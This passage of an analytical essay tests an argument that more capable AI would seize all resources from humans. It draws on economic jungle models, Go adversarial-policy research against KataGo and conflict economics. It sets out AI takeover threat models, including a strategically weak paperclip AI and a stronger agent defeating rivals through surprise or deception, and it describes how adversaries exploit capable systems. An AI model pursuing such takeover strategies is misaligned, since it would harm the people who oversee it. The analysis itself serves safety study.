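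An efficient allocation may also be worth far less than the most valuable one. Suppose a stronger agent values house A at £11,000 and house B at £10,000, while a weaker one values A at £50,000 and B at £10,000. The stronger agent takes A, and the two houses are together worth £21,000 to their occupants. If the agents swapped, the total would be £60,000. The weaker agent would be willing to pay for the swap, but it cannot do so without enforceable payments, and the stronger agent would lose £1,000 by swapping without payment. Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026), in *The Market and the Jungle*, prove that, with everyone's occupation held fixed, a market with enforceable payments maximises the total value that people put on what they have, whereas the jungle need not.

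### How much the strong can use

Piccione and Rubinstein expect some readers to object to the limits on consumption. They acknowledge that the model would be uninteresting without them, because the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They accept that people's desire for wealth may have no bound, but they attribute this to a wish for influence, display or status, which they think economists should not model in the same way as basic needs.

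This is a reasonable defence of a model of people eating and sheltering. It doesn't cover agents whose goals can make use of any amount of resources, and we can't learn from the jungle model whether AI systems would have such goals. But the remark does show that the weak agents' prospects depend on the limit on consumption. Imposing that limit amounts to dropping premise 4, and if the premise is restored, the strongest agent takes everything.

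Richter and Rubinstein work out the simplest case, in which agents divide a single pie and each has an ideal amount. Starting with the strongest, each agent takes its ideal amount until too little is left for the next one. That agent takes what remains, and all weaker agents get nothing.

The following numbers are an original illustration of this rule. Suppose there are 100 units of some resource and each agent can use 30. The first three agents take 30 each, the fourth gets 10, and the fifth gets nothing, as does everyone after it. More generally, if the supply is W and the agents can use c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, agent k gets whichever is smaller, cₖ or what remains after the agents above it have taken their fill:

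W − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ₋₁)

If the agents above it can use everything, it gets nothing.

Under this rule, at most one agent is partly satisfied. With 100 units and agents who each want 30, the first three get all they want, the fourth gets 10, and the rest get nothing. The amount left for an agent depends on how much the agents above it want in total, so if each wants only 10, the tenth does as well as the first. Doubling the supply to 200 fully satisfies six agents instead of three, but if each agent also wants twice as much, the number stays at three. A single insatiable agent leaves nothing for those below it, however little they want. If the second agent has no limit, the first still gets 30 and the second takes the other 70.

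Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds an AI system to the jungle model, alongside humans of varying strength. The system's only goal is to make paperclips. It takes all the resources if it is stronger than every human and could still benefit from more after taking them all. If the second condition fails, some resources remain for humans. Gans points out that making paperclips currently requires certain metals and equipment, so the system would have no use for most other things. But it might learn to make paperclips from a wider range of materials, which would give it a use for more resources. The limits on consumption that Piccione and Rubinstein treat as given would then depend partly on the system's own research.

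Gans also questions the ranking. He assumes that the paperclip system begins with no power, and that it can gain power efficiently only by switching on a separate AI system that specialises in gaining it. The specialist would outrank the paperclip system and could keep the resources for itself. Foreseeing this, the paperclip system would leave the specialist off, stay weak, and trade with humans for its materials. The danger of being outranked therefore applies to AI systems as well as people, but the argument depends on AI systems being no better than humans at building a powerful assistant that shares their goals. Gans grants that the danger to humans returns if a system can increase its own power while keeping its original goal.

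### Similar and different tastes

In the pie jungle everyone wants the same thing, but agents competing for houses may want different ones, so a low rank can be much less of a disadvantage. The calculation below is also original, though *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) proves a general formula that covers it.

Suppose there are N agents and N houses, and the agents choose in order of strength. If they all rank the houses the same way, the k-th strongest agent gets its k-th choice, so the weakest gets the house that everyone likes least.

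Suppose instead that each agent's ranking is random and independent of the others'. When agent k chooses, k − 1 houses have already been taken, and these are random with respect to its ranking. Its favourite is still available with probability (N − k + 1)/N. The N − k + 1 remaining houses occupy random positions on its list of N, evenly spaced on average, so the best of them has an expected position of (N + 1)/(N − k + 2). For ten agents and ten houses, the results are as follows.

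| Position in the ranking | Choice obtained, identical tastes | Chance of first choice, independent tastes | Expected choice obtained, independent tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1st | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 3rd | 80% | 1.22 |
| 5th | 5th | 60% | 1.57 |
| 8th | 8th | 30% | 2.75 |
| 9th | 9th | 20% | 3.67 |
| 10th | 10th | 10% | 5.50 |

Only the weakest agent does no better than a random draw, which would on average give it choice 5.5, because it must take the one house left. The ninth agent chooses between two houses, which improves its expected result to 3.67. With a hundred agents and a hundred houses, the ninetieth agent can still expect something between its eighth and ninth choice.

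The word "chance" in the argument's conclusion describes the last agent correctly but the others badly, even though all of the others except the strongest are also weaker than some agent. For the ninth agent, luck determines which two houses remain, but it then picks the better one, so its outcome depends partly on its own choice.

A ranking leaves weaker agents unsatisfied only if goods are scarce and the agents above them either want the same goods or want very large amounts. It is optimistic to assume that agents' tastes are independent when the goods are land, energy or money, because these help with nearly any goal, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds. Two agents with entirely different final goals may therefore rank such resources in much the same order.

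When tastes differ, the strongest agent may not get the most sought-after thing. Richter and Rubinstein describe four agents and two clubs, each with room for two members. The strongest agent prefers club A and the other three prefer club B. The strongest joins A, the next two fill B, and the weakest is left with A. If memberships had prices that kept everyone in place, B would have to cost more than A to keep the weakest agent out. The strongest agent would then hold one of the cheaper memberships and be fully satisfied with it.

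The same result holds when agents are ranked by wealth. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants own gold and want only houses. Nobody uses force, but the merchant with the most gold gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of the rest, and so on, just as if they had chosen in order of strength. The poorest merchant gets the house that the others left.

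### Losses that benefit nobody

Weaker agents can also lose things that stronger ones don't particularly want. Richter and Rubinstein give a case with two houses, where the stronger agent doesn't mind which it has and the weaker one does. If the stronger agent takes the house that the weaker one prefers, the result is an equilibrium, because the weaker agent can't take the house and the stronger one has no reason to switch. It is also inefficient, since a swap would help the weaker agent without making the stronger one worse off.

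Later researchers found more cases of this sort by relaxing Piccione and Rubinstein's assumptions about preferences. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper, Houba and Luttens (2025) survey this research and report that some jungle equilibria are inefficient unless stronger agents voluntarily give gifts, and that others need voluntary trade to be efficient. Suppose there are two left gloves and one right, and a stronger agent wants gloves only in pairs. If it takes all three, the spare left glove is no use to it, but a weaker agent who wanted a single glove for handling hot pans goes without. Nobody can take the spare glove from the stronger agent by force, so the weaker agent can get it only as a gift.

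As an example of trade, suppose there is a kilo of apples and a kilo of pears. The stronger agent can eat a kilo of fruit and doesn't care which kind, while the weaker one likes variety. If the stronger agent takes all the apples, swapping half of them for pears would leave it no worse off and give the weaker agent the variety it likes, but again the stronger agent has no reason of its own to make the swap.

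Production creates the same difficulty. Piccione and Rubinstein extend their model by replacing the fixed stock of goods with all the bundles that the society could produce, and they find conditions under which a unique and efficient equilibrium still exists. But in closing remarks under his own name, Piccione explains that this sidesteps a problem. Several combinations of inputs may fully satisfy the strongest agent, and it may choose among them without considering the next agent. For example, if coal and timber heat its house equally well, the strongest agent might burn the timber that the second agent needs for building. Piccione suspects that production makes such inefficiency more common.

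Carbajal and colleagues avoid the problem by giving later choosers more freedom. Each agent in turn picks the arrangement it likes best out of all those that leave every stronger agent as well off as before. The second agent could therefore switch the first one's stove from timber to coal. They prove that the resulting allocation is efficient, but note that this follows from the procedure and that their definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee it. A stronger agent that really was indifferent to a change that helped a weaker one would have no reason either to refuse it or to grant it.

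Under Premise 5, weaker agents can thus lose out even when there are enough goods to satisfy everyone. But these losses would also be the easiest to prevent, because the stronger agent would need to care about the weaker one only enough to break ties in its favour.

Caring about what others have doesn't always make things more stable, though. Richter and Rubinstein consider three houses arranged in a circle, where a stronger agent can force a weaker one to swap places. The strongest agent, 1, wants to live immediately clockwise of agent 2, and agent 2 wants to live immediately clockwise of agent 1, so only one of them can be satisfied at a time. The other forces the weakest agent, 3, to swap and gets the position it wants. That leaves the first one dissatisfied, and it does the same, so there is no equilibrium. Agent 3 has to keep moving, but agent 1 can't secure the position it wants either,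 despite being the strongest.

### Taking first and trading afterwards

In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, no trade takes place after the strong have taken what they want. Houba and Luttens allow the two sides to trade afterwards. They also let the stronger side impose any division of the goods, but only within a certain range, and property rights protect the weaker side outside that range.

Houba and Luttens work through an example with two agents and two goods, with four units of each good. Both agents want some of each good, and the weaker agent starts with everything. With seizure alone, the stronger agent would take 2 units of the first good and 2⅔ of the second, leaving the weaker one with 2 and 1⅓. Both would then gain by trading. How they share the gains depends on their bargaining power, which is separate from strength in the model.

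If the weaker agent has all the bargaining power, it ends up with about 1.7 units of each good, which is slightly better for it than what it had after the seizure. The stronger agent gets about 2.3 units of each and is exactly as well off as before the trade.

If the stronger agent has all the bargaining power, it first seizes 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. It likes this bundle less than the best one it could have taken, but the weaker agent is left with 3 units of the first good and none of the second, and so badly needs to trade. After they trade, the stronger agent has 3¼ units of each good and the weaker one has ¾ of each. The weaker agent would have been much better off if trade had been impossible, because the stronger one would then have taken the bundle it liked best and left 2 units of the first good and 1⅓ of the second. Houba and Luttens conclude that voluntary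 trade would rarely begin from the allocation in the original jungle model.

This time, the weaker agent keeps something because the stronger one cannot seize everything, not because the stronger one has had enough. Neither agent in the example ever tires of either good, so if the stronger one could seize anything it liked, it would take all eight units and leave nothing to trade. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar reading of their own model, in which the limits on consumption stand for how much an agent can defend, though they warn that their efficiency result might not hold under that reading.

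## Whether agents can be put in one order of capability

The jungle model assumes an order of strength that everyone knows and nobody disputes. Premise 1 (ranking) makes a similar assumption about agents in general. The order has to rank every pair of agents and contain no loops in which A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A. It also has to hold in every kind of conflict and stay the same when someone learns a new skill or gets a better tool.

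The most obvious obstacle to a single order of capability is a loop, in which each agent can beat one rival but loses to another. Suppose three siblings want the front seat of a car. The eldest can shove the middle one out of it, and the middle one can shove out the youngest. The youngest can make the eldest give up the seat by wailing, which the middle one can ignore. Whoever has the seat, someone else can take it, so none of the three is "the weaker agent", and each gets to sit in front some of the time by their own efforts.

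### Comparing every pair

One way to rank agents is to let them compete and see who wins. Another is to list what each can do and see whose list includes the other's. Comparing lists never produces a loop, because if A can do everything B can, and B can do everything C can, then A can do everything C can. But it often can't rank two agents, since each may be able to do something the other can't.

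Tarsney states this difficulty mathematically by asking which of several situations would give a single agent more power. He treats power as the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. On his simplest definition, one situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. This definition seldom ranks the options in real choices, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He also tries looser definitions, which measure how widely an agent can influence outcomes, regardless of which outcomes they are. These rank more pairs of situations but still leave some unranked.

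Tarsney then proves that some gaps must remain, because no complete ranking of situations by power can guarantee that an agent with unknown goals will be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. His proof uses a pair of situations, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

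An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should prefer the power to rule out an outcome, because it can then guarantee itself a good result. Boosting a good outcome would still leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should prefer the power to boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't say which situation is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants.

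His theorem is about one agent's options, but rivals can differ in the same way. One state might have a veto in an international body while another has enough money to get most proposals adopted. Which state is more capable depends on whether the two mainly want to prevent things or get things done. A defender of premise 1 could answer that we only need to compare agents where they conflict, and that one side prevails in each conflict. That is a fair answer, but it means ranking agents by their results, which can form a loop where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

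Comparison also gets easier as the gap between agents grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability has every lottery available to it, so on his simplest definition its position ranks above any that offers fewer. More than one agent can have absolute power, however. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting them, so each has absolute power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and won't give way.

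### How a game splits into ranks and cycles

Researchers who train game-playing programs have worked out how to measure loops, because loops can stop a program from improving. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). They call a game transitive if every player has a rating f and each result is simply the difference between two ratings:

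φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

They call a game cyclic if every player's results average to zero over the population, so that wins against some opponents balance losses to others. They prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on aligning language models, gives a simple way to find the two parts. A player's rating is its average result against everyone. The transitive part is the differences between ratings, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

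Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Rock ties with itself, loses to paper and beats scissors, so its average rating is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0. Paper and scissors also average 0. Because all three ratings are equal, the transitive part of the game is zero and the game is entirely cyclic.

Most games are a mixture. Suppose A beats B by 4 points on average, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If a player's rating is its average margin, counting a zero against itself, A's rating is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1.

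| Match | Result | Part due to ratings | Part due to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A against C | −1 | 2 | −3 |

C has the lowest rating but beats A, which has the highest. If the cyclic part had been 1 instead of 3, A would have beaten C by a point and the ratings would have predicted every winner. A higher-rated player loses only when the cyclic part of a match favors its opponent by more than the gap in ratings. So the claim that a big enough lead makes loops irrelevant is about the size of the ratings gap relative to the cyclic part.

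Ratings can hide a loop, since every player has an average whether or not a loop exists. They also depend on who is in the population. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with two copies of scissors. Rock's average then rises to 1/4 and paper's falls to −1/4, although nobody plays differently. Someone who had watched only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems outclassed may belong to a loop that nobody has yet seen in full.

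### Whether cycles disappear at high levels of skill

*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), a paper on the rating system used in chess, places real games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic. Premise 1 would be better supported if competition between agents became more transitive as they became more capable. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that something like this happens in games that people enjoy.

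The height of their spinning top represents skill, and its width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. It is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where players of similar skill have different styles, and one style may do well against a second but badly against a third. It narrows again towards the top because fewer styles work against very strong opponents.

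To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues built about a thousand players for each of nine games. They ran standard search programs at various depths and with different random seeds, and included some that tried to lose. The real games, including Go on a three-by-three board, showed the expected shape, though some cycling remained even among the strongest players.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but nobody plays Go the way these strategies do, and they would be weak against ordinary opponents. Each player uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is following, and both then play so that the designated winner wins. If the spinning top were a good picture of conflict in general, cycles would be common among mediocre agents and rare among very capable ones.

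### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a loop in which players beat which others, and it includes KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search that looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits make KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

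Researchers trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It first faced early, weak versions, then later ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead. While planning a move, it could query KataGo's network to predict its reply, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

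The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next thousand games.

So they trained another. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often noticed the danger only one move before the capture. The trick worked against the original KataGo too, without the restriction on passing:

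| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move even on expensive home hardware.

Yet the adversary is bad at Go. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, most amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

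Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill rises, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. People call KataGo superhuman because it beats humans and other programs, whereas a strategy's height on the spinning top depends on how it fares against the other strategies in the game, including strange ones that players rarely use. A program that falls for a simple trick may therefore be lower on the spinning top than its record suggests. This reading is consistent with the spinning top but weakens premise 1, because even an overwhelming record against the usual opponents doesn't establish an agent's rank.

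### Whether the strong can repair their weaknesses

A stronger agent can learn to resist a trick that has beaten it and still lose to a variation. In December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to teach the program to resist the ring trick by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of fifty games against a version of KataGo using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

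Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this contest further and tested three defences, starting with the developer's own. Against KataGo's December 2023 version, a newly trained attacker won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The developer added more practice positions, but another attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. They also found an attacker that won 91 percent of games at 512 visits with a new trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position.

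For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but the final attacker beat it in 90 percent of games, and in 42 percent when the defender used 65,536 visits. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The new program reached the level of top humans, but lost 78 percent of games to an attacker trained against it.

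Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took eighteen times as much computing as defending against them. One attacker trained against the final defender won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Even so, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, because a new attack was always found, often with a small fraction of the computing used to train the defender.

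In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the weakness persists. Rings vary in size, in the shape of the group inside them, in how many moves each side needs to capture the other, and in many other ways, which creates a vast number of cases. Rings seldom come up when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't apply well to them. A new attacker finds and exploits one or two of the remaining flaws.

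Humans have much less trouble with these tricks than KataGo does. According to Tseng and colleagues, a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring trick, and the variants that fool KataGo are all about equally easy for people to handle. So an agent can be much stronger than humans on average and still be worse at noticing its own mistake. The evidence up to 2024 supports the view that strong agents can defeat particular tricks, but gives much less support to the idea that they can find and fix every weakness before someone exploits it.

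### When the order depends on the contest

The experiments above all concern a single game. An agent may also rank high in one activity and low in another, as a calculator does. The separate rankings can be combined into an overall one, for example by placing A above B if A is better at most activities, but the result can contain a loop even when none of the separate rankings does.

In Colonel Blotto, which Balduzzi and colleagues use because it has so many cycles, players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing what their opponents do. In one version, each player has six soldiers, the larger force wins each battlefield, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game.

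| Player | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In a game of Blotto with three battlefields, suppose A beats B on battlefields 1 and 3, B beats C on 1 and 2, and C beats A on 2 and 3. Each battlefield has a clear order from strongest to weakest, but there is no overall order. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto doesn't have the shape of a spinning top either. As the strategies got better, a player needed to mix more of them to be safe.

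They treat this as a reason to set Blotto aside, since people designed it for studying game theory and not for fun. It matters more for premise 1, because a struggle over land, money, votes and public opinion involves dividing limited effort among several contests, and in that respect seems to resemble Blotto at least as much as chess.

Uneven ability helps a weaker agent only if it can move the conflict to an area where it is strong. In Go, the adversary could steer the game towards rings of stones. If a stronger agent can choose the area of conflict, its weaknesses may never come up.

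Some activities also leave little room for ranking agents. In its list of counterarguments, AI Impacts questions how much useful skill there is above human level in some tasks. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that it has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, yet a careful child can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Go leaves more room for skill, but we can't infer from Go whether persuasion or running a company does too. Even where quality has a low ceiling, an agent may still displace others by being cheaper or faster.

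### Learning and tools

A ranking of agents may change after the weaker ones study the stronger ones. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI program KataGo two games to one. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and had spent months studying KataGo. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that humans would have struggled with three if they hadn't trained with AI for ten years.

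Park's remark is an expert's guess, and three games are a small sample. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Learning has apparently narrowed the gap without changing who is stronger. The match also shows that the winner depends on starting position as well as skill, and the argument about AI usually assumes that humans start with nearly everything.

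Tools can change an order of capability faster than practice can. AI Impacts argues that one should compare advanced AI systems with humans who have the best tools of the time, including AI, rather than with unaided humans. If Shin could consult KataGo before every move, he would play about as well as KataGo. A new AI system far better than any unaided person might therefore be only slightly better than a person using last month's system.

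This is a good objection to comparisons between a future machine and a person with only simple tools. It is weaker if the person slows the team down. A player who approves every move the Go program KataGo suggests adds nothing to its strength, and in work that has to happen in milliseconds, waiting for her approval would make the results worse. The objection also assumes that the tools do what their users want. If the tools have goals of their own, a person using them is relying on another agent to act for her.

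### Whether a large lead makes this irrelevant

A defender of the argument can accept much of this, because premise 1 is stronger than the prediction about AI requires. It would be enough if every sufficiently advanced AI system beat every human in the conflicts that mattered. There could still be loops among the AI systems and among the humans, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but these would not help any human against any AI system. Czarnecki and colleagues describe games with this structure, in which players fall into layers, everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, and loops occur only within layers.

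The Blotto example shows how a lead can create such layers. Suppose a fourth player has nine soldiers and puts three on each battlefield. It beats A, B and C, and would beat any other arrangement of six soldiers. To avoid losing, a rival would need at least seven soldiers, four to win one battlefield and three to tie another. With 50% more soldiers, the fourth player ranks above the other three even though they beat one another in a loop.

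But the advantage has to be general. If the fourth player put all nine soldiers on the first battlefield, it would lose to A, B and C. KataGo was far stronger than humans on average, but it still had a serious weakness. So an agent with a large average lead may still have serious weaknesses, though the Go experiments don't show that every powerful system has one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

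The Go attackers also had advantages that humans in a real conflict might lack. They could play any number of games against an opponent that never changed, and losing had no consequences. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about six years. An AI system trying to take power could change its behaviour after the first attempt to stop it, and people might not get a second attempt. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

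Before any such conflict, though, the people who build an AI system can be in much the same position as the Go attackers. They can keep a frozen copy, test it as often as their resources allow, and record what makes it fail. Their best chance of beating a more capable system may therefore come while they still control it, but only if they look for its weaknesses then.

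## Whether the stronger side wins everything

Suppose that there is a single order of capability after all, and everyone knows who ranks above whom. Premise 3 (decisiveness) adds that the stronger side gets its way in a conflict and loses almost nothing in doing so. The jungle model assumes this, but economists who study conflict usually assume neither part and instead derive the outcome from how much effort each side has reason to put in.

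### Turning effort into shares

Their main tool is the contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its share of a prize. If side 1 puts in effort F₁ and side 2 puts in F₂, the most widely used version gives side 1 a share of

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

and side 2 gets the rest. The number m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort turns into a larger share.

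| Decisiveness (m) | Share with twice the effort | Share with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 97% | more than 99.9% |

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the share can be read either as a portion of the prize or as the probability of winning all of it. A third of the land is worth having for someone who wants farmland, but if she wants the only front seat in a car, a one-third share can only mean a one-in-three chance of getting it, so she will usually sit in the back.

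If m grows without limit, the side with the larger effort always wins. Hirshleifer notes that the engineer Frederick Lanchester's standard equations for military combat assume this. The first half of premise 3 is therefore an extreme case of the formula. It is hard to say how close real conflicts come to it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a higher m means less randomness in who wins, but they knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from data.

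### The paradox of power

The formula takes effort as given, but a side with few resources may choose to put a larger share of them into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that this is why poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones.

In the version of his model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the contest success function determines each side's share. A side that puts more resources into fighting gets a larger share, but the pool is smaller because that side produces less.

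The numbers in this section, apart from one example of Hirshleifer's below, are original calculations from the models. Suppose one side has resources of 140, the other has 60, and m is 1. Side 1 ends up with

F₁ / (F₁ + F₂) × (200 − F₁ − F₂)

Side 1's best choice of fighting effort, F₁, satisfies (F₁ + F₂)² = 200F₂, given side 2's effort, F₂. Side 2's best choice satisfies (F₁ + F₂)² = 200F₁. Both can hold only if F₁ and F₂ are equal, and then each must be 50. Together they spend 100 on fighting, which leaves a pool of 100. Each side takes half, so both end up with 50, although side 1 started with 140 and side 2 with 60.

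This happens because each unit of resources put into fighting shrinks the pool by one unit, whichever side it comes from, and both sides are fighting over the same pool. They therefore have the same reason to fight and put in the same amount, which is 36 percent of the richer side's resources and 83 percent of the poorer side's.

The poorer side now has as much as the richer side, but both have less than they would if neither could take from the other. The poorer side has 50 instead of 60, and the richer side has 50 instead of 140. Fighting has used up half of what the two sides could have produced.

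A poorer side may not have enough resources to match the richer side's effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the two sides end up equal only if the poorer has more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is a third when m is 1. If m is 1 and the sides start with resources of 180 and 20, the poorer side spends all 20 on fighting and the richer side spends about 43. They finish with about 93 and 43. The richer side's advantage has fallen from 9:1 to roughly 2:1, and this time the poorer side has gained, since alone it could have produced only 20. A side ends up with nothing only if it has no resources to fight with.

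Greater decisiveness eventually reverses the effect. These are the results for the sides that start with 140 and 60:

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends | Poorer side spends | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 41 | 33 |
| 5 | 76 | 60 | 49 | 15 |
| 10 | 74 | 60 | 59 | 7 |

The richer side increases its initial lead of seven to three only if m is above about 3.8. When m is 10, the contest is decisive enough for the richer side to take nearly 90 percent of the pool and mostly get its way, but it uses more than half its resources to do so.

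The paradox depends a good deal on the common pool. The richer side does badly partly because everything it makes is open to capture, which gives the poorer side a great deal to win. A side that could lock its wealth away would do much better. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also warn that the equal outcome may not hold in a more general model of production, with diminishing returns to each side's inputs. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) model groups whose members also fight among themselves, and the paradox holds within a group but not between groups. If humans and AI systems faced each other as two groups, that would be a reason to expect the paradox to help the weaker side less.

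### When one side fights better

So far the sides have differed in wealth, and a unit of effort has counted the same for both. The argument about AI is more often about differences in ability. Suppose both sides have wealth of 100, m is still 1, and each unit of side 1's effort counts as much as ten units of side 2's.

Each side again chooses its best effort given the other's. The total spent on fighting is still 100, but now the weaker side spends about 76 of it and the stronger side only 24. The stronger side gets 76 percent of the pool and the weaker side gets 24 percent. In general, the ratio of their shares is the square root of the advantage:

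| Advantage in fighting | Stronger side's share | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 76% | 24% |
| 100 times | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The square root appears because the weaker side fights harder as it falls further behind, while the stronger side can ease off. This reduces the weaker side's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. If a superintelligence were a million times better at fighting than humans, the first half of premise 3 would be nearly true even if the contest were only modestly decisive.

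The second half would still be false in this model. The pool is always 100, half of what the two sides could have produced together, so the stronger side ends up with less than 100 however large its advantage. It could have produced 100 by itself if neither side had been able to rob the other. The other side used up most of what it might have won by resisting. A stronger agent that could foresee this would try to stop its rival from fighting back, through surprise, deception, or an offer of terms.

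Being better at production has the opposite effect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when two sides are equally good at fighting, the one that produces more from the same resources gets the smaller share. A side that is four times as productive as its rival gives up four units of output for each unit of resources it moves into fighting, so it fights less and ends up with a third of the pool.

An agent that is better at both fighting and producing is like an agent with more resources. If side 1 is twice as good as side 2 at both, the two finish equal. If it is ten times as good, it gets about 70 percent. So an AI system that outdoes people at medicine and engineering as much as at conflict has more to lose from a fight than one that is only good at fighting.

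### Keeping something after losing

Hirshleifer criticises the formula used so far for implying that a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort at all. Surrender is therefore never sensible, and peace can't last, because when neither side is making an effort, either could take the whole prize with a very small one.

He proposes a version in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts, where e is the usual mathematical constant and k plays the part of decisiveness:

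1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400, and the other values it at 100. The first side spends about 66 on the contest. The second spends nothing, because fighting back would cost it more than it could expect to win, and it still keeps about 7 percent of the prize.

Hirshleifer thinks the ratio version suits open battlefields where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference version suits conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He adds that even if nobody resists, finding and carrying off everything worth taking requires effort.

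Several of these protections would be weaker against a very capable opponent. An AI system that could watch every valley would leave fewer refuges, and it wouldn't get tired as an army does. Collecting the last few percent might also take less effort. But the winner would still have reason to collect them only if they were worth more to it than that effort, which depends on its appetite for more (premise 4).

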